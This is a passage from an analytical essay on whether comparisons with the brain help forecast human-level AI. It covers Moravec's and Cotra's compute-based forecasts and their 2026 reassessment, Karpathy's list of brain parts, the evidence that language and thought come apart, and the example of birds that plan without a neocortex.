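Hinton's own figures also illustrate the problem with judging AI by its number of connections. A TIME profile of him projected that AI systems might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, and linked his fears to the moment when they reach the size of a human brain. Hinton said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections in 2023, and he gave the same figure in February 2026. In the later interview he also said that models had been no good at mathematics a few years before, and that some now win gold medals. Anyone waiting for the count to approach 100 trillion before worrying or being impressed would still have been waiting while models made this progress.

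### What a parameter count can show

Parameter counts are still useful for comparing models with one another. If two models have the same design and learn from the same text, the larger one usually predicts text better. The count also determines how much memory a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, far more than a laptop's working memory.

A model's parameter count also limits how many facts it can hold. At two bits each, Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters can store less than a gigabyte. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model lacks the capacity for much factual knowledge, which shows in its low score on trivia questions, and suggests connecting it to a search engine. The model matches the larger PaLM on an exam that rewards reasoning as well as recall, but it can't make up for its limited storage on questions that test only recall.

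The same kind of calculation can show whether a large model contains a copy of all its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 could memorise about 2.4 trillion bits. Its training text was roughly 60 trillion characters long, and even very good compression leaves about one bit per character, so the compressed text would be about 25 times too big to fit. Morris and colleagues studied much smaller models, so the exact limit is uncertain, but their estimate would have to be too low by more than a factor of ten for DeepSeek-V3 to hold all of its training text word for word.

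## Forecasting AI's arrival from the brain's computing power

Several well-known forecasts compare brains and computers by speed instead of storage. Forecasters estimate how many calculations a brain performs each second, extend the trend in computer hardware, and infer that human-level AI will arrive at about the time computers catch up. Later versions used the number of calculations needed to produce a brain, through either one person's upbringing or the whole of animal evolution.

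These forecasts have a much better record than the rumour about GPT-4, but it is less clear how much of their success is due to the comparison with the brain.

### What Moravec forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most famous forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system. He explains in *The Universal Robot* that he compared it with computer vision programs that also detect edges and motion. A computer would need about a billion calculations a second to keep up with a retina, roughly the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got ten trillion (10¹³) calculations a second for the whole brain, or 10,000 Crays. To predict when computers would reach that speed, he worked out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the past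 century and extended the curve.

Critics and defenders disagree about the date he arrived at. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, and treats the prediction as a failure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.)

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec used 2010 as a date for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion calculations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. A description of the book from the Social Science Research Council says it predicts human equivalence within 40 years, or by 2028. The book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common within 50 years, or by 2038.

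Moravec explained the gap between the two hardware dates in a 1998 article available from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that supercomputers were coming close to the power of a brain, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI researchers would have to wait until computing power was cheap. About 2028 is therefore a better reading of his forecast than 2010. The earlier reading is understandable, though, because he thought computing power was the main obstacle, and a reader could infer that a rich enough laboratory would succeed sooner.

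The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that several supercomputers had already passed ten trillion calculations a second, including one that Virginia Tech had just built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. (Yudkowsky gives the year this happened as 2008, which is too late.) In 2017 a $700 graphics card for video games passed the same speed, but human-level AI had still not arrived.

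Moravec's account also shows how much his estimates changed. In 1974 he thought a trillion calculations a second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply them in about ten years. For his second book, *Robot* (1999), he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That alone raised his estimate for the brain from 10 trillion to 100 trillion. His predicted date hardly changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

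Moravec gave an interview in 2026. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he thinks AI is developing broadly as he predicted and that the rest won't take long. But he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for particular functions, and he did not foresee that neural networks would develop their abilities from data. His forecast of the date will still have been about right if human-level AI arrives near 2028.

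### Estimating the brain's computation

An estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) describes how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, given the right software. Nobody can measure this speed directly in the brain, because neurons don't perform such operations. The estimate depends on how much of the brain's activity the software has to reproduce.

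The most careful attempt is a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts signals:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- The average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ pulses reach synapses each second.
- Reproducing the effect of one pulse at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

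Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. The range spans a factor of 10,000 because each step is uncertain and the uncertainties multiply. The average firing rate is hard to measure because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. The last step is the most disputed. If a synapse only adds a fixed amount to a total, one operation is enough, but if the timing of pulses and the state of nearby synapses matter, it takes many more. Imitating every cell in detail would take even more computation, about 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications a second for the whole brain even with the small Branch-ELM network.

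Carlsmith's second method, which Moravec used, is to find a computer program that does the same job as one part of the brain and scale up its computing requirements to the whole brain. This can give much lower figures because the program doesn't have to do the job the way the brain does. In his 1998 article, Moravec calculated that his estimate allowed about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one.

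A third method uses energy to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, by a law of physics called Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

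Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. He added that the right software might be very hard to create. Moravec's figures of 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ are lower than 10¹⁵, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is higher, but all three lie within the range Carlsmith got by counting signals.

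### Cotra's anchors

Moravec asked when a computer could run something like a brain. But developers also have to train the model, which takes far more computation than running it for a second. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, focused on training in her 2020 report on forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra considered several guesses, or anchors, for how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

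| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Rough size in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 3 × 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 3 × 10³⁶ | 15% |
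| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that no realistic amount of computation would be enough with 2020's methods.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they borrow only one number from the brain. Cotra took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied it by ten, on the assumption that human engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution. This gives a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of a task. She estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and used trends from existing AI systems to work out that it would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example is a task of eight hours (about 3 × 10⁴ seconds), training takes

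10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Task length matters because a model learning to plan a project may have to work for days before it gets feedback on whether the plan was good. Each thousandfold increase in length multiplies the computation needed for training by a thousand.

The genome anchor treats evolution as the training process and the genome as what it learned. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model has few parameters, but each training example is long because a genome's fitness becomes clear only after a good part of an animal's life. The evolution anchor is a cruder estimate that multiplies the time animals have had neurons, about a billion years or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, by an assumed rate of around 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all their brains together, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

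Cotra treated each anchor as a spread of possibilities and combined them into one probability distribution. For each future year, she then estimated how much computation the largest AI project could buy, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance). According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

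### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because developers have already passed it. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the lifetime anchor is only about three times as much. If the anchor had been right, developers could have afforded to train human-level AI in 2020.

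Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three lifetimes, by the same rule applied to its active parameters. Developers now rarely publish such figures for their largest models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and six years of that growth from GPT-3 gives around 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, or about 700 lifetimes.

So a human lifetime of computation was not enough with 2020's methods. But the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. If it continues to fall by a factor of three each year, training a model as good as the best of 2026 will take 10²⁴ FLOP by about 2032. Someone might then conclude that the lifetime anchor was right, although nothing about the brain would have changed.

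### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, objects to the whole method because the computing power AI requires depends on how much people know about building it. In his view, the arrival date depends on the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build AI, and the computing power required at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power on a graph, but they know almost nothing about how much is required. The brain supplies a single data point, the amount that natural selection needed with its very different methods.

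Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, which is about what home computers of the 1980s already used. That forecast would fail because brains and chips use energy so differently, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only a short chain of steps, perhaps 100, when it recognises a face, and it has to compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. Some tasks should therefore need far less computation on a chip than in a brain.

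Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate based on the methods of 2020 would probably be too high for any later year, because people learn more efficient ways to build things and rarely forget them. He gave mixture-of-experts models as an example, though he said he didn't expect them to matter much. They have since become a standard way to save computation.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had not assumed anyone would build AI by training a brain-sized network by brute force. She had argued that once this expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably succeed by that route or a cheaper one, so her estimate is a soft upper limit on how long AI will take. Cotra wrote that the model was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", only the chance that enough computation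 for one route would be available.

Karnofsky replied to the point about the 20 watts that he would take energy seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more energy, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use, and if there were no better measure. Computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. This is a good reply, and it fits Mary Hesse's rule that the shared feature in an analogy should be causally connected to the property inferred. More computation measurably improves AI systems, whereas more watts help only by allowing more computation.

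Yudkowsky's objection still counts against treating a brain-based figure as the most likely requirement, because an upper limit doesn't show how far below it the true requirement is. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged that AI would almost certainly not be developed the way the calculation assumes. Yet he also used the calculation to argue against early dates. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and said he would struggle to understand anyone who put it above 50%. One of his reasons was that there would not be enough computation by then if AI has to learn from long tasks, but an upper limit on the computation required can't support that conclusion.

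Yudkowsky himself misjudged deep learning. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at something like a GPT-4, so he expected a new kind of AI to overtake it. The transformer, with many improvements, has instead gone far beyond that level.

### The 2026 review

In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By then its median date, in the 2050s, looked about 20 years too late. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI.

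The comparison uses effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If a developer has twice as much computation and needs half as much for the same result, effective computation has grown fourfold. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, which was a 3.6-fold increase in computation multiplied by a threefold improvement in algorithms. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.)

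Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for developers also training each model for longer. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected. Correcting this raises the annual growth factor from 3.6 to about 8.3, which is most of the way to 10.7.

Cotra's mistake was in her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, which had nothing to do with brains. She based it mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve at a broad task that nobody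 could yet measure than at one simple benchmark.

The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research found algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. But the adjustment explains less than a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out the weakness at the time, although his main objection was to the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

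Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's allows for AI speeding up AI research, a change that had moved the original median from 2053 to 2043. The 2030 date is a corrected forecast that hasn't been confirmed. Alexander's evidence for it is that it matches what other forecasters now think.

### How much did the brain contribute?

If the corrected forecast turns out to be right, it may look like a success for the comparison with the brain. A rough calculation shows why it would be weak evidence for that. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches Cotra's medium-task anchor of 3 × 10³³ around the end of 2029. At 3.6-fold a year it gets there in 2038. (Cotra's own median was later still, because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to larger anchors.)

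At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the anchor moves the forecast date by only three years. Anyone who had known the true growth rate and guessed a number between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, for whatever reason, would have forecast a date between 2026 and 2032.

Alexander found the same thing when he looked at the anchors. Cotra's estimates barely change if he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, because the very large and very small anchors roughly cancel out. He leaves open whether this means the method worked or Cotra was lucky. Luck would be less surprising than it sounds, since that anchor already had the largest weight, and the genome anchor and the middle of the whole range are both close to it.

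The estimate of the brain's speed still matters. In the neural network anchors, an error in it almost doubles when measured in powers of ten, because a larger model also needs more training examples. If the brain is ten times as fast as Cotra assumed, the training requirement rises about sixtyfold. Carlsmith's range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ therefore becomes a range of about seven powers of ten in training compute, or seven years at the actual growth rate. That is more than most of the disagreement among forecasters today, but less than the two decades by which the wrong growth rate moved the forecast.

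The comparison with the brain probably helped most at the start, in 2020, when many people thought human-level AI was too remote to put a date on. The anchors suggested that it required a finite amount of computation, which developers might reach within decades. They also ruled out some early dates based on the view that AI needed only as much computation as a person uses in growing up. GPT-3 had come within a factor of about three of that amount without coming close to human ability.

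Evidence from AI systems has now started to replace the anchors, and Alexander makes two arguments that don't depend on how fast a brain is. Models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, which he argues rules out the idea that AI only has to master tasks of that length. He also thinks AI probably doesn't have to master tasks that take a person several years, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces.

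### Forecasts without the brain

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, publishes some of the most detailed current forecasts. Its model derives from Cotra's. Effective computation grows until it reaches the amount needed for a milestone, such as an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters set that amount differently from how Cotra did.

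In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) relied mainly on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. By August they had added two more measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). All three gave similar dates. Each starts from what AI systems already do and extends the trend to the milestone, so none requires an estimate of what the brain does. *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the group introduced the model, does include a section on the older approach of extrapolating computation with the brain as the anchor.

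The newest forecast is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

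The main reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They turn such figures into dates using six methods, none of which uses a comparison with the brain. One extends the recent trend in how good AI is at choosing research directions, and gives the second half of 2027. Another extends the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and gives late 2027. A third uses staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives the middle of 2028.

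Methods that leave out the brain avoid one uncertain analogy, but they still have to apply results from one setting to another. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that measured task lengths don't carry over to real work. He compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecasts implied lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

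A gap of that size matters less than it seems if both measures grow at the same rate. Kokotajlo estimated in April that task length was doubling every four months, and at that pace AI would make up a factor of 33 in about 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. As with Cotra's forecast, the date depends more on the rate of growth than on the starting point. The November forecast is less open to Naam's criticism than earlier ones, because it rests mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, not on task length.

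## Cortex: inferring missing abilities from missing brain parts

People also judge how far away human-level AI is by listing the brain parts that have yet to be built. They match a language model to one region, usually the cortex, and conclude that it can't do what the other regions do.

### Karpathy's list of parts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave the best-known recent list. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast episode from October 2025, asked him which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to replicate. Karpathy answered with brain regions:

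- The transformer is like "some piece of cortical tissue".
- Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, are like the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use for planning.
- Reinforcement learning does a bit of what the basal ganglia do. These are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help animals learn from reward.
- The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, has no obvious counterpart.
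- Nobody has really replicated the amygdala, which he linked to emotions and instincts, or various other ancient parts.
- The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, may not matter for thinking, so developers can perhaps skip it.

Karpathy compared the transformer to cortex because both are general. Developers can train a transformer on text, audio or video, and the cortex can also adapt to unfamiliar input. He mentioned experiments that rewired animals' brains. In the best-known ones, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

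Karpathy called these analogies imperfect and doubted that anyone should be trying to build an analogue of the human brain. Earlier in the interview, he had said he was "very hesitant to take inspiration from it" because evolution produced the brain and developers don't run evolution. He still summed up by saying that not all the brain parts were "checked off yet".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called this answer a "type mismatch" because he wanted to know which capabilities were missing, not which physical parts. Karpathy's treatment of the cerebellum supports this objection. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet Karpathy was willing to leave it out because it might not be needed for thinking. He was already choosing parts for the list based on which abilities he thought mattered, so the list can't be independent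 evidence of which abilities matter.

### What the estimate of a decade rested on

When Patel asked "why a decade?", about a quarter of an hour before the list of parts, Karpathy's answer didn't mention the brain. He said he had spent some 15 years watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. The remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and "it just feels like a decade to me." The problems he named were things agents couldn't do, such as operate a computer reliably or remember what someone had told them. Given the episode's title, though, a listener could easily take the list of parts as the reason for the forecast.

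Karpathy later gave a more specific reason. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small chatbot from start to finish, and coding agents had been little help. When eight chips train a model together, they have to combine their results at each step. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He thought they had too much memory of how people usually write such code. Patel pointed out that AI would need to write unusual code to speed up AI research, and Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

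Nothing on the list of brain parts explains that failure well. A hippocampus might help a model remember yesterday's session, but these models were misreading code in their current input.

Karpathy was also holding agents to a high standard. In a blog post about the interview, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern. Agents that write code by running tools in a loop already existed, and Willison thought they were very good. According to Fortune (2025), Karpathy described his timeline as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

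Mowshowitz rejected the list of brain parts but accepted the trouble with nanochat as relevant evidence for longer timelines. That seems right, because anyone can give the next model the same coding task and see whether it does better, while it isn't clear what result would show that a model had gained the equivalent of an amygdala.

### What agents have done since

The next models soon did better. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives one of his examples, a dashboard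 for analysing video that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), he said that by March he thought he had not typed a line of code since December.

Agents even became useful on nanochat. In March 2026 Karpathy had a system, autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments with little supervision to find better ways to train the nanochat model. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, applied a variant to Liquid, web page template software that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. According to Willison, the agent ran about 120 experiments and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. The project's 974 automatic tests let the agent check that it hadn't broken anything.

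In October Karpathy had said that nobody would hire these systems as interns. At an event in April 2026 he said, "Right now the agents are like interns" (his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). The following month he joined Anthropic, where he is helping to launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). This is close to the work he had thought models were worst at. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

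Karpathy did not credit any of this to a new part. He said that the latest models were of higher quality, stayed coherent for longer and kept going on large tasks. An outsider can't rule out that a company quietly changed its design, but Karpathy attributes what models can and can't do to training. He says they are best where software can check their answers and where a company has chosen to train them. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, and he thinks this was because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data.

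The remaining failures fit this explanation better than the idea that models are missing parts. If a model lacked a part that supplied common sense or judgement, we would expect it to struggle with every task that needed that ability. But Karpathy described models that can reorganise a 100,000-line program yet may advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there too.

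He still has criticisms. In April he complained of bloated, brittle code and said models couldn't help him simplify microGPT, a tiny program for training a language model. This failure resembles the one with nanochat, so the evidence for his longer timelines is weaker but still there. He thought the companies had not yet trained models for this kind of work, and he saw no fundamental obstacle. He gave no new date for AGI in these remarks, and nine years remain of the decade he predicted.

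Karpathy has also become more explicit about the limits of biological comparisons. In December 2025 he wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that language models are "inappropriate to think about through an animal lens" because they differ from animals in their design, data, training methods and the pressures that shaped them.

### Language and thought

A better-supported argument from brain regions concerns language. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish two skills. Formal linguistic competence means knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a sense of what other people think.

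In people, language and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually on the left side, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. Those tasks use a different set of areas, called the multiple demand network, even when the problem is in words.

Brain damage can also separate language from reasoning and knowledge. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, usually because of a stroke, but some can still play chess, do sums and work out what caused what. People with semantic dementia can keep talking while losing their knowledge of the world. They may not know that pumpkins are typically orange, even when they are asked using pictures instead of words.

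This is far better evidence than a resemblance between a transformer and a piece of tissue. It supports the modest conclusion that fluent writing alone doesn't show that the writer can reason, since one skill can exist without the other. Among early language models, GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and Mahowald and colleagues report that GPT-3 was good at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones.

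Mahowald and colleagues also thought that training a model to predict the next word would give it formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. They suggested that models that succeed at real-life language use would need to be modular, with separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. Developers could build this separation in, or it could emerge during training. But they also said that functional competence was not out of reach for models based on language, and that in theory a system without modules could behave the same way as one with them.

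The claim about training has held up fairly well. Companies used more than next-word prediction to train today's reasoning models. Karpathy writes, in a review quoted by Willison, that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a major new stage of training in 2025, and that models learned to break problems into steps during this stage.

The claim about modules looks weaker, at least for modules that developers build. In humans, reading code relies on brain areas outside the language network, yet by 2026 it was one of the things language models did best. Agents use separate programs for tasks such as running the code they have written, but the same stack of transformer layers produces the sentences, the code and the choice of what to run.

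Separation that emerges in training is harder to test, because almost any specialisation inside a model could count. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for it in five models by finding the circuit each model used for each of ten tasks. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as the comparison with the brain would suggest. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no single "language network". A circuit for one formal task did perform better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which is some sign of a looser grouping.

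*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises a different objection, that language and thought may not have developed separately even if adults use separate mechanisms for them. A chess player who loses language at 60 learned the game decades earlier, probably with the help of someone's explanations. Mahowald and colleagues accept part of this, noting that children who get access to language late also learn late to reason about other people's minds, and that knowing number words helps people represent exact numbers. If people use language to build other abilities, a model might learn reasoning from text, however adult brains are organized.

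### Cortex or hippocampus?

Karpathy's list of missing parts assumes that a transformer is like cortex. Comparing the transformer to another part of the brain gives a different list, and neuroscientists had already made such a comparison. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens connected the transformer to the hippocampus, for which Karpathy could find no obvious counterpart.

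The hippocampus helps animals to find their way as well as to remember events. In some neuroscientists' models, it stores pairs, each consisting of a code for a place (*p*) and a code for what the animal sensed there (*s*). To recall what is at a place with code *q*, the memory compares *q* with every stored place. In a simplified form, it returns

(*p*₁·*q*)*s*₁ + (*p*₂·*q*)*s*₂ + …

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add step that scores a query against a key in attention. Attention does nearly the same thing as this memory, with keys in place of the *p*'s and values in place of the *s*'s. The main difference is that the softmax turns the scores into shares.

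Suppose an animal has seen a tree at place (1, 0) and a rock at place (0, 1), and now has only a vague sense of where it is, (0.8, 0.6). The simple memory returns a blur of 0.8 of the tree plus 0.6 of the rock. Multiplying the scores by ten and applying a softmax gives 88% tree and 12% rock.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens modified a transformer to learn its representations of position from an animal's movements. Some of its units then behaved like grid cells and place cells, which fire when an animal is at particular locations. The researchers argued from the mathematics, rather than from this resemblance, that the transformer is closely related to neuroscientists' models of the hippocampus. This leaves open whether the hippocampus itself works that way.

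In *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the independent researcher Seol takes the comparison much further and argues that the whole field has standardised on an artificial hippocampus and mistaken it for a general-purpose cortex. Seol's list of missing parts contradicts Karpathy's at several points.

| | Karpathy | Seol |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer resembles | Cortex | The hippocampus |
| Hippocampus | No obvious counterpart | Already present, as the transformer |
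| Basal ganglia | Partly present, as reinforcement learning | Still to build, as a gate that controls other modules |
| Working memory | Already present, as the context window | Still to build, as a separate buffer |
| Vision and hearing | The same general transformer can learn them | Each needs its own kind of module |

Both lists describe the same kind of AI system, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what it can't do. Knowing more about brain anatomy wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Karpathy and Seol matched different features of the transformer to brain parts. Karpathy chose its generality, while Seol chose the way it binds items together and predicts sequences.

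Seol does have a good argument for building in more structure: it can save data. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn that neighbouring pixels belong together, because its design builds that in. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 196, and treats them much like words in a sentence. It can still learn to recognise images, but it needs more examples. A missing structure may therefore increase the data needed to learn an ability without making it impossible to learn.

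### Birds that plan and a model that rhymes

A missing brain part implies a missing ability only if nothing else can do that part's job. Biologists once concluded that birds lacked some cognitive abilities because they have no neocortex, and had to withdraw that conclusion.

Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered tissue that makes up most of the human cortex. Around 1900 the German neurologist Ludwig Edinger thought most of a bird's forebrain was enlarged basal ganglia, and anatomists named its regions accordingly. The names encouraged the view that birds act mainly on instinct. In 2004 an international group of researchers replaced many of these names, because much of the bird forebrain corresponds to the pallium, which gives rise to the cortex in mammals.

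By then there was growing evidence that some birds are very clever. In a 2017 experiment by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, ravens, which belong to the crow family, learned that a particular stone would open a box of food. The researchers took the box away and later offered the birds a choice of objects. The ravens usually took the stone, even when the box would not return for 17 hours. Critics replied that the birds might have valued the stone only because it had led to food before. Parrots show signs of planning too. Some Goffin's cockatoos carry two tools to a box that needs both, and tend to bring only one when one is enough.

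Birds show that planning doesn't require six layers of cells, so someone who had looked only for a neocortex would have underestimated them. This doesn't mean that a brain can plan without any specialised area. Birds have a region at the back of the forebrain that seems to do much the same work as the prefrontal cortex, and a 2020 study found that parts of the bird pallium are wired more like cortex than anatomists had thought.

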